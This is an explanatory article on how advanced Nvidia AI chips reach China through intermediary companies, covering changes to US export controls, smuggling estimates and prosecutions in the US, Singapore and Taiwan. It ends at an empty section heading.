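# Intermediary companies in AI chip smuggling: when hardware imports exceed declared operations

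## The US controls on AI chips and the companies between Nvidia and the user

AI chip smuggling is the movement of advanced AI processors to countries or buyers that need a US export licence to receive them and do not have one. Most of the smuggled chips are bound for China. They are graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers use to train and run AI models, and the known cases overwhelmingly involve GPUs from the American company Nvidia. The GPUs usually travel inside servers, which commonly hold eight each. Server makers, distributors, resellers and cloud companies operate between Nvidia and the final user. According to prosecutors and journalists, large shipments have reached China through such intermediaries, only some of which had a real business.

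The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Export-control lawyers call the central offence diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a destination or user other than the one declared, without the required licence.

### What BIS has controlled since 2022

A BIS rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised those controls, justifies them on the grounds that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

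The 2022 rule restricted chips partly by interconnect speed, the rate at which they exchange data with one another, so Nvidia designed two slightly weaker chips for China, the A800 and H800, to stay within that limit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a legal way of complying. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that the China versions were only 10 to 30 per cent weaker than the chips sold elsewhere. In October 2023 BIS replaced interconnect speed in the test with total performance and performance density, which brought both chips under the controls.

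In that revision, in force from 17 November 2023, BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries that raise security, missile or arms-embargo concerns. It added a headquarters test, under which a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China would face a presumption of denial wherever it operated. Singapore and Malaysia were not among the added countries, so a company there with no Chinese parent could still buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, and in practice this remained so for three years.

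In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for exports to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made to comply with the earlier controls. Washington lifted that restriction in July. China then restricted H20 imports itself, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

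In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. The conditions include testing in the United States and, according to the Federal Register text, a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to American customers. The first licensed H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved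 AI chips to China* (2026).

The largest change for intermediaries came on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as having a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and, for the first time, restricts large-scale renting of computing power to Chinese companies. Congress may tighten the controls further. In early December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding stricter chip bills to the year-end defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

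Almost all the conduct in the cases below took place before November 2026. At that time, a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia did not have to convince BIS of anything before buying servers, and investigators had to find out what happened to the servers after a purchase that looked lawful.

### Why a sale abroad can still break US law

A Malaysian company may need American permission to sell a computer it owns, because the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, apply to the goods as well as to the first seller. They cover exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user or use within a single foreign country. Whether any of these needs a licence depends on the class of the item, the destination, the end user and the end use, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Under the foreign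 direct product rule, BIS also claims jurisdiction over foreign-made goods that derive from American technology, and for advanced chips that claim extends worldwide.

Suppose a Malaysian data-centre company bought a server in 2024 and did not need a licence for the purchase. If it kept the server in Johor and used it for its own customers, it broke no rule by owning it. Sending the server to Shenzhen would have been a re-export to China and required a licence, as would sending it to Hong Kong, which US export law treats as part of China. Selling it to a Chinese group's subsidiary in Malaysia would also have required a licence, because even though the server stayed in the country, the sale was a transfer to a controlled end user.

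Liability depends heavily on what each company knew. Grunewald and Fist explain that an exporter commits a crime only if it violates the rules wilfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without proof of knowledge but is reportedly reluctant to do so. A server maker that sold in good faith to a convincing buyer therefore faces much less legal risk than an employee who helped the buyer deceive it.

Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so traders there can advertise sales that would face prison sentences in the US. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online platforms and found 132 listings for controlled GPUs and servers, though some were probably fake or for counterfeit goods.

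### From Nvidia to the end user

Nvidia typically sells its GPUs to partner companies that build servers, such as Super Micro and Dell. It knows which partner bought the chips. On large orders it often also knows the declared customer, because the buyer, the server maker and Nvidia negotiate the deal together. On smaller orders it may know only the partner.

The server maker knows who placed the order, who paid and where the machines are supposed to go. It also has whatever the buyer declared about the end user. That declaration is a weak point. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) describes controls that depend on someone checking end-user certificates against real destinations, and certificates can be false. Chips and servers also commonly pass through Taiwan and several Southeast Asian companies before they reach a customer, which creates more points where the goods can go somewhere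 other than the destination on the paperwork.

Some servers go straight from the maker to an AI laboratory or a cloud company. Others pass through one or more distributors and resellers, each of which knows its own supplier and customer. A reseller may not know what its customer's customer intends, or may know and hide it from the manufacturer. The cloud operator, which installs the servers in a data centre and rents out their computing power, knows where the machines are and who rents them. Companies further up the chain can learn this only by asking, visiting or monitoring. The end user may be a tenant who never handles the hardware, or a company in China that keeps the servers in its own machine room.

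Banks can see the payments. Morrison Foerster advises them to look for money from a company with no evident link to the buyer or recipient on the shipping papers. A bank may therefore see a Chinese payer that the server maker never deals with, without knowing what the payment was for.

BIS relies largely on exporters to screen buyers and report suspicions. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) said that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where chips were supposed to be, and proposed a register of exported chips. Grunewald and Fist argue that the law also rewards ignorance, because a company that has done the limited checks needed to avoid liability gains nothing legally by learning more. Nvidia has answered that illicit trade would be "a burden on our business, not a benefit".

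The news site The Information used interviews and procurement documents to reconstruct one order, which Grunewald and Fist retell. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100 GPUs, roughly 300 servers' worth, for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a Malaysian company with a website and an email address, and rented data-centre space to hold the equipment. The order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. Some weeks after delivery, the GPUs left for China. An inspector who came before then would have found the right hardware at the declared address, but a visit only establishes where servers are that day, and the buyer could move them afterwards.

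### Diversion, purchase abroad and rental

News coverage of Chinese access to Nvidia hardware often runs together three arrangements that US law has treated very differently.

Physical diversion means the chips themselves enter China without a licence. This has been illegal since October 2022 for chips above BIS's thresholds, regardless of who bought them or how many borders they crossed.

A Chinese-owned company may instead buy chips for a data centre it runs in, say, Malaysia. The hardware stays outside China, but such sales have needed a licence since November 2023 because of the headquarters test. Some exporters apparently doubted whether that requirement still applied after the AI Diffusion Rule was abandoned, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that it did.

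For years, US controls were looser on renting out computing power than on shipping chips. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power through a grid or cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that a foreign data centre could therefore sell computing time to customers who could not legally have been sent the chips. Restrictions on particular end uses and listed companies still applied.

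The November 2026 rule narrows this freedom. A shipment now requires a licence if a party to it knows that the chips will serve a data centre giving Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Operators already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the duty covers a later change of use, even by a holder who took no part in the original sale. It also calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

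A cloud company has diverted no servers to China if they are all in the data centres where it said they would be, even if all its customers are Chinese. Having many Chinese customers also does not explain why servers are missing from a data centre.

### Front companies, pass-through buyers and cloud operators

Intermediaries differ in how much genuine business they have, which determines what an outsider can learn from examining them. A front company hides the buyer's identity and has little or no relevant business of its own. Janford Realtor, a Florida company that US prosecutors say ordered AI chips despite having no legitimate role in the chip industry, fits this description. Checking such a company's registration and website may be enough to raise suspicion.

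A pass-through buyer is an operating company that orders hardware in its own name and sends it on to someone else. It has staff, premises and perhaps some servers of its own, so confirming that it exists does little to show whether it keeps what it orders. Orders too large for its operations may reveal that it is passing hardware on. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the Southeast Asian buyer, called Company-1 in the indictment, could not have stored or used the quantities it was ordering.

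Cloud operators are the hardest of these companies for outsiders to assess, because they routinely buy thousands of GPUs. Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the best-documented dispute, presents itself as a cloud operator. Only comparing such a company's purchases with the machines installed at each site can show whether some GPUs have gone elsewhere.

The categories overlap. A cloud operator that installs half its servers and forwards the rest is a pass-through buyer for the half it forwards. The terms are also used loosely. Epoch AI calls the Super Micro buyer a pass-through entity in one passage and a front company in another. The distinction matters in practice because a company with real data centres can give plausible answers to questions that a shell company cannot.

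### How much hardware has reached China

In October 2023, CNAS's best guess was that hundreds of AI chips, plausibly the low thousands, were being smuggled into China that year, mostly by independent entrepreneurs. It expected smuggling to grow as AI became a higher priority for the Chinese state and industry, the gap between legal and banned chips widened, and the rising number of controlled chips in the world offered more chances to divert them. It estimated that a concerted effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year.

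By June 2025, estimates exceeded that forecast. Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Early reports had described tens of chips at a time, while later ones described brokers selling hundreds or thousands. Part of the increase reflects better information, since the 2023 guess was based on very little. But the single order for 2,400 H100s was about as large as the whole trade CNAS had thought likely about a year earlier.

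Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, published its estimate of AI chip smuggling in April 2026. Its central estimate for 2024 and 2025 together is about 466,000 chips. Because many were from the newer, faster Blackwell generation, they amount to some 660,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that converts each chip's capacity into a number of Nvidia H100s by comparing how many 8-bit operations each performs per second. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

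Epoch AI reached that range by estimating the same flow from both ends. At the export end, it compiled allegations of diversion from indictments and press investigations, which totalled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to account for claims that might be false or overstated, then scaled it up to include undetected smuggling. For the scaling, it assumed that between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion is detected, with a median of about 25 per cent. At that median, there are about four diverted chips for every one detected. Epoch AI ran the calculation many times, drawing a random value for each uncertain quantity, and obtained a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

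At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of grey-market vendors (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the chips each might sell in a year (from about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors. This gave a median of about 700,000, with an even wider spread than the export-end estimate. The published figure is a blend of the two estimates, with more weight on the export end because indictments supply specific quantities.

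The detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI had no measurement of chip smuggling itself, so it chose the rate with reference to tax evasion and corporate fraud. It acknowledges that the evidence cannot settle whether the true rate is closer to 10 or 80 per cent. Two companies also account for almost nine-tenths of the total alleged, Super Micro with about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed with about 111,000. No court had tested either allegation when the estimate appeared.

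An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, well within Epoch AI's range. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because the analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI modelled its resale calculation on CNAS's. All three estimates share assumptions about vendors and volumes. They are much stronger evidence that the trade grew from very small to substantial than they are for any particular number. None of them includes computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad.

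### Why a surplus of imports is not proof

Epoch AI treated its two largest entries differently because the evidence for them differed. Prosecutors had obtained an indictment in the Super Micro case, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in servers went to China. Its lower bound for Megaspeed is zero, because the evidence there was a shortfall between recorded imports and the machines counted in Megaspeed's data centres.

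Unaccounted hardware is the chips a company is recorded as importing, minus those shown to be installed, stored or lawfully resold. It can have innocent causes. Servers may be in a warehouse until a data centre has power and cooling for them, or at a site the count left out. The company may have sold some to a buyer who needed no licence. Import records can contain errors, and they may date from a different month than the inspection.

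The same caution applies to whole countries. Grunewald and Fist note that sales to Singapore made up 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, although only about 300 AI companies had been founded in all of Southeast Asia since 2013, and infer that a reasonable share of the chips was really bound for China. But hardware sold to a Singaporean company need not stay in Singapore. In early 2025, Singapore arrested three people over $390 million of servers that had gone to Malaysia, and the dispute was over where they went next.

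Imports well above visible capacity therefore justify demanding an explanation, especially as the gap widens or persists. To establish diversion, an investigator needs evidence of where the missing machines went, such as shipping records, serial numbers that turn up in China, payments from the real buyer, or an admission from someone who took part.

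## Front companies in the United States: Janford Realtor, Hao Global and Earthmade

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China through his company, Hao Global. Prosecutors have accused the people behind Janford Realtor, a Florida company with a property firm's name, and Earthmade Computer, a Californian server reseller, of similar smuggling. Each company allegedly bought its hardware inside the United States, where a buyer needs no export licence, and then sent it abroad.

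### Janford Realtor

Janford Realtor, LLC, of Tampa, never took part in a real estate transaction, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors say its owners, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, used it as a front to buy GPUs for China. An indictment unsealed in November 2025 charged both men, along with Jing Chen, a Chinese national on a student visa, and Brian Raymond, who ran an electronics company in Alabama.

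According to Fortune (2025), Ho, Li and Chen allegedly looked for customers in China, then placed orders through Janford and another American company not named in the indictment. Raymond allegedly supplied GPUs through his own business. The goods went through Malaysia and Thailand.

Prosecutors describe two completed exports and two that law enforcement stopped. In the completed exports, the group allegedly sent 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. That is enough chips for about fifty servers. One of the stopped shipments consisted of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s, and the other of 50 H200s. The government is seeking forfeiture of the H200s.

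The wire transfers from China totaled more than $3.89 million. SFist's *East Bay Man at Center of Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia Supercomputers* (2025), citing local press, traces the money to two Chinese companies registered in Hong Kong. Prosecutors allege that the group used fake contracts and lied about where the GPUs were going. Their announcement does not name the supposed or actual end users, or explain how agents discovered the two shipments they stopped.

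If the allegations are true, Janford could get at least some of its GPUs without explaining to a sceptical seller why a property company wanted supercomputers, because Raymond was in on the scheme. Raymond also had standing in the industry. Corvex, which he had advised as a consultant, was about to hire him. Corvex told Fortune that it had no part in the alleged conduct and had withdrawn the offer.

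The charges in these cases are still accusations, and each export-control violation carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (1 December 2026) covers five prosecutions, including all three in this section. It reports guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, but does not link the judgments or the ruling to particular cases.

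### Hao Global

Hsu founded Hao Global in Sugar Land, a suburb of Houston, in 2014. It was inactive until October 2024 and then operated from a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*. Nicholas Ganjei, the US Attorney in Houston, called it "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources" (KEDT, 2025). Hao Global claimed to resell GPUs lawfully to customers in the United States, Malaysia and Thailand. In fact, Hsu was getting his leads from companies in China, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*.

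Hsu and the company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, and the plea became public on 8 December. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. That sum includes attempted exports, though news reports have sometimes treated it as the value of the chips China received. Court papers cited by Covering Katy News show $160.8 million of chips bought or ordered and $53 million paid, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. The BIS agent Tyler Fox, in *Criminal Complaint* (2025), a sworn statement against another defendant, puts the purchases at no less than $60 million. On any of these figures, Hao Global had agreed to buy but never received well over half of the $160 million in hardware.

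Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China, some of it through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. That is nearly as much as Hao Global paid for chips. Money from China therefore seems to have financed almost the whole business, which fits Ganjei's description of a company with no resources of its own.

The Wire China, a news magazine that covers China's economy, used court documents to reconstruct the purchases from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. In October 2024 Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight GPUs and forms the core of an AI server, so this order covered as many as 480 GPUs at about $22,500 each. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company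 in Shenzhen.

Hsu travelled to North Carolina in November to inspect the goods. A courier then took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong, with paperwork that described them as "Computer Servers". Hsu had acknowledged in writing that controlled products could not leave the country without a licence, which later made it hard for him to claim that he had not known the rules.

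### The $55.6 million Lenovo order

Hao Global's next Chinese customer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as the deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. Hsu told Lenovo that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. Exporting the chips to Thailand did not require a licence at the time.

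The 2,400 GPUs work out at about $23,000 each, including their share of the baseboards. The company in eastern China that The Information wrote about was prepared to pay $120 million for the same number of H100s, more than twice as much. The two prices are not strictly comparable, because baseboards are only part of a server and the deals took place at different times, but the difference is large enough for several middlemen to profit.

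The deposit was less than 3 per cent of the price, so Hao Global could open a very large order with little money. Bank records give unusually clear evidence of who was behind the order, because they show the same sum arriving from Hong Kong two days before Hao Global paid the deposit. An investigator who saw only Lenovo's books would have found a Texas company paying its own deposit.

The evidence leads only as far as a logistics company and does not show who was going to use the GPUs. On paper, one person owned Fortune Global. But The Wire China found that its website was registered with an email address belonging to Shengda, a Shenzhen company that handles logistics for data centres, and that it was described as a Shengda subsidiary in a supplier's regulatory filings. Shengda did not reply to the magazine's questions.

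Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions. The first was for 32 baseboards, which hold at most 256 GPUs and would be worth about $6 million at the average price. Hsu tried to export them through Atlanta, where BIS agents stopped the shipment on 24 February 2025. According to CyberScoop, the shipment carried incorrect and misclassified shipping information.

### What changed after Atlanta

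The detention kept 32 baseboards out of China but did not end the purchases. Eighteen days later, on 14 March, Hao Global arranged for another batch of GPUs to leave the supplier's distribution centre, according to Fox. The Wire China does not report whether Lenovo had heard about the detention by then.

After Hsu's own shipments had drawn attention, the GPUs moved instead through a network that hid both the product and the sender. The March batch went to a warehouse in New York at the request of a Chinese logistics company. Prosecutors allege that workers in New York-area warehouses covered Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN", and that the export paperwork described the goods as adapters.

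That network had weaknesses too. In government export records, agents found "adapter" shipments to an address near Toronto's airport, starting on 12 March. The filings listed the shipments as needing no licence and left the export-control classification blank. The named seller was a Colorado company whose address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it. An analyst could have found much of this from a desk, but Fox's account suggests that agents looked up the filings only in May, when they already had a warehouse to investigate.

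They had learned of that New Jersey warehouse on 10 May. An undercover agent went there two days later and watched two men relabelling baseboards. BIS then removed the equipment. The people expecting it thought the undercover agent had stolen it. They offered him $1 million for its return if they could inspect it first. Fox alleges that Benlin Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a Chinese data-centre company, organised the inspectors and agreed to keep them from mentioning China. After the inspection, the money arrived in an account the government had set up. Three lorries came for the goods the next morning, and BIS agents detained the shipment.

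The detained hardware, which Fox values at about $30.3 million, included 91 H200 baseboards, or 728 GPUs. Two bills of lading in the warehouse named a Massachusetts retailer as the seller, so not all of the hardware came through Hao Global. Hao Global was evidently one of several companies supplying the same network, and closing it would not have cut off the supply.

Hsu agreed to cooperate and faced up to ten years in prison. His sentencing was originally set for 18 February 2026. Yuan and Fanyue Gong, a New York businessman accused of running the relabelling, pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors announced the case the same day President Trump opened H200 sales to China. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council staff member, told CyberScoop that prosecutors still had to enforce the law as it stood at the time of the sales. In any case, Hsu had never applied for a licence.

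### Earthmade Computer

Earthmade Computer, in City of Industry near Los Angeles, looks like a company that would buy servers. Its website offers a wide range of Supermicro-based machines, a Dell server and several Nvidia products (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). Federal agents arrested its owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026. He is charged with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money (US Department of Justice, 2026, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*).

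Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others used Earthmade to buy more than $300 million of servers with controlled GPUs and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore. They allegedly gave the American manufacturers false documents that named acceptable end users in countries where exports needed no licence. EconoTimes notes that the paperwork looked valid when the servers left. The Justice Department has not identified the manufacturers.

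IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) describes the most detailed allegation, which is that Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million in January 2024 and that they went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list indicated that the servers contained GPUs that needed a licence for export to China. In March an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official by email that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

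Each of those servers cost about $280,000. If that price was typical, $300 million would have bought a little over 1,000 servers, or around 8,500 GPUs at eight to a server. That is more than the roughly 7,000 GPUs Hao Global ordered, of which it received only a fraction. The calculation is rough because server prices vary a good deal with configuration.

Between January and October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia, according to prosecutors. Shipping companies are normally paid to move servers and have little reason to buy them, so the payments suggest that someone else supplied the money. In the published allegations, prosecutors trace these payments only as far as Malaysia, unlike the wires in the Janford and Hao Global cases. The payments make up only part of the $300 million, perhaps because the alleged scheme began before the payments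 that prosecutors counted.

An FBI official went further and said that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. The order of 27 servers does not show this by itself, since the email mentions only a buyer in China. IANS notes that the FBI's allegation remains unproven in court. The case was two months old at the start of December 2026. The three charges carry maximum sentences of 20, 20 and 10 years.

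### Is a technology company harder to spot?

Janford Realtor's name alone would have shown a seller that its orders didn't match its apparent business. Hao Global's name was not suspicious, but a seller who visited would have found an empty office, and one who checked its history would have found ten years of inactivity before a sudden rush of GPU orders. These checks would have raised little doubt about Earthmade, because resellers buy servers for other people and it would not be unusual for one to order machines it had no room to install.

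If the charges are accurate, Earthmade was closer to a pass-through buyer than to a front company. The useful evidence was in particular transactions, which raised the questions of whether the named end user was real and wanted that many servers, and why shipping companies were paying for them. A manufacturer could have investigated the end user, but it would probably have seen nothing odd about the money, because the Malaysian companies paid Earthmade, which placed the order itself. Earthmade's bank was better placed to notice the unusual payments.

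Earthmade's paperwork may also have been harder to fault at the border. Agents in Atlanta could detain Hsu's shipment because its description was wrong, but Earthmade's January 2024 packing list apparently described the contents correctly, and Malaysia was a lawful destination. The alleged lie was about what would happen to the shipment after Kuala Lumpur. Under the November 2026 rule, officials could ask about the end user before such a shipment left.

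The timing fits the idea that a real business gives better cover, although three cases cannot prove it. BIS stopped a Hao Global shipment within five months of the company's first order. Earthmade allegedly shipped servers over two years, and Lui was arrested almost two years after that. But investigators may have taken longer to build the Earthmade case, or may have known about the company much earlier and waited. The comparison also leaves out companies that nobody has caught, whose cover worked best.

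### What a seller can check at the first sale

Because a domestic sale needs no licence, the seller's questions may be the only check before the goods reach a port. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, describes the smuggling as a clear failure of self-policing. It recommends that Congress require stronger checks and limit Chinese companies' access to American AI chips wherever they operate. Stronger checks might have caught Hao Global, but a limit on Chinese companies alone would not have, because Hao Global is an American company owned by a US citizen.

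Lenovo did carry out some checks. Its compliance staff dealt with Hsu over the end user, and he signed the acknowledgement of the export rules. Court documents give no indication that Lenovo took part in the smuggling, and the company told The Wire China that Hsu had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. It described the transaction as "a standard U.S. domestic sale". That description fits the $10.8 million order, for which Hsu named an American end user, but is less convincing for the $55.6 million order, because he had told Lenovo the GPUs were going to Thailand.

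Erich Grunewald, one of the researchers behind the CNAS smuggling estimate, asked whether Lenovo should have done better due diligence. The public record does not include everything Lenovo checked, so it is unclear whether the company was careless, but the record does show that the checks relied heavily on Hsu's own word. Lenovo could have tested his story by contacting the Thai company independently or visiting Hao Global's office, and either would have cost very little compared with the $55.6 million order. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, also wants sellers to do more, but thinks trying to eliminate smuggling altogether would be too expensive.

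Nvidia says its checks worked in a case from March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. According to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia said that the would-be smugglers had failed its due diligence several times and received no GPUs from it. This is Nvidia's own account, and a buyer turned away by one seller can still try another. A supplier who already knows where the GPUs are going also has no reason to ask, and prosecutors say that the supplier in the Janford case was one of the conspirators.

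## Prosecutions in Singapore and Taiwan

In Singapore, lying to a server maker about who will use its servers is a crime, even if the maker asked because of another country's export rules. Singapore does not enforce American export controls, but its prosecutors have used this law against people whose servers may have ended up in China. Taiwanese prosecutors have also had to rely on domestic offences in a case against employees of Nvidia and Super Micro.

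### The Singapore fraud case

On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations in Singapore and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Prosecutors charged three men the next day. Two of them, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, were executives at Aperia, a group of Singapore technology companies. The third, Li Ming, is a Chinese national who allegedly controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. In March, prosecutors said the case involved $390 million of transactions, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025).

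The servers came from Dell and Super Micro and passed through Singapore to Malaysia. On 3 March 2025, K. Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for home affairs and law, said that fraud means making false statements to induce someone to act as they otherwise would not have (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). In this case, he explained, the buyers allegedly misled the suppliers about where the servers would end up, and the suppliers sold to them.

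Later charges allege simpler lies. In March 2025, prosecutors accused Wei and Woon of falsely assuring Super Micro that the servers would go only to the authorised recipients, according to Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*. In April 2026, police charged Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer of Aperia International, with conspiring to falsely tell Dell that the company would be the end user, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026).

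The later wording makes the charge easier to prove. Prosecutors must show that Aperia's executives knew they were buying for someone else, but they do not have to show who that was or which country the servers reached.

In July 2026, prosecutors brought more charges and accused companies for the first time. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) describes a conspiracy that ran from November 2023 to February 2025 and also deceived a third supplier, Asus. Three of the companies belong to the Aperia group: Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech and Aperia Cloud Services (II). The fourth is Luxuriate Your Life. Li allegedly told Super Micro in November 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would hold the servers and lease them to other companies, which would have made it sound like a cloud operator. He also allegedly posed as an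 employee of the company he controlled. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia, Dell, Super Micro or Asus of wrongdoing, according to The Edge Singapore.

### Why ministers called the case independent

Shanmugam said the case was "unrelated" to speculation about evasion of US export controls. He said it began with an anonymous tip-off, not from any government, and that Washington had made no request. US lawmakers had already singled out Singapore in a January letter about shipments to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), and American officials were investigating whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through third parties there.

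His claim is legally correct, because a Singapore court can convict Wei without deciding whether any server needed an American licence. But in practice the fraud charge is closely connected to US export controls, because a buyer who lies to a server maker about the end user defeats the check that BIS relies on. Shanmugam himself said that the servers might contain items under US control, and that Singapore expected companies to take account of other countries' controls.

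In 2025, Singapore's customs service began investigating possible breaches of the country's own trade laws, the Customs Act and the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act. Shanmugam suggested that declarations to Singapore's agencies might have been false. The charges police have since described concern statements to suppliers, money laundering and company offences, but not customs declarations.

In any case, customs law would miss much of the trade. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales in 2025, but only 1 per cent of the chips were used there, according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never cross its borders. Customs officers cannot inspect those chips, but fraud law may still apply if someone in Singapore lied to obtain them.

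### The bungalow and the 917 servers

Prosecutors allege that Wei put about S$38 million of criminal gains towards a house worth about S$55 million. Police have barred its sale. Wei, Woon and Lim also face money-laundering charges over payments into their personal bank accounts.

On 13 November 2026, prosecutors extended the case to companies that had allegedly bought servers from Aperia. Shi Bingzhe was a director of one such company, Superphi, and chief operating officer of another, NJ Global Financial. AsiaOne reports that the two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Shi faces one charge per transaction. According to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026), the charges accuse him of consenting to money laundering by the two companies. Police say he had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers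 were the benefits of Aperia International's fraud.

Prosecutors can therefore treat the hardware as criminal proceeds and charge a later buyer who never spoke to Dell or Super Micro. If the 41 sales took place, they are also strong evidence that Aperia International was not the end user of those machines.

With eight GPUs each, the 917 servers would hold about 7,300 GPUs. At $280,000 per server, the price in Earthmade's January 2024 order, they would have cost about $257 million, or two-thirds of the $390 million that prosecutors cited in 2025. The comparison is rough because prices vary and prosecutors gave their figure before adding Asus to the case.

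By early December 2026, prosecutors had charged five people and six companies, and none of the cases had reached a verdict. Wei's lawyers say that he and the three Aperia companies will contest all the charges. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) quotes the lawyers' request that the authorities take "regulatory flux" into account. US rules changed in November 2023, the month the alleged fraud began, and a buyer could have misunderstood them. Such a misunderstanding would be a weaker defence against the charge that Aperia's executives knew it was not the end user and said that it was.

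### What happened beyond Malaysia

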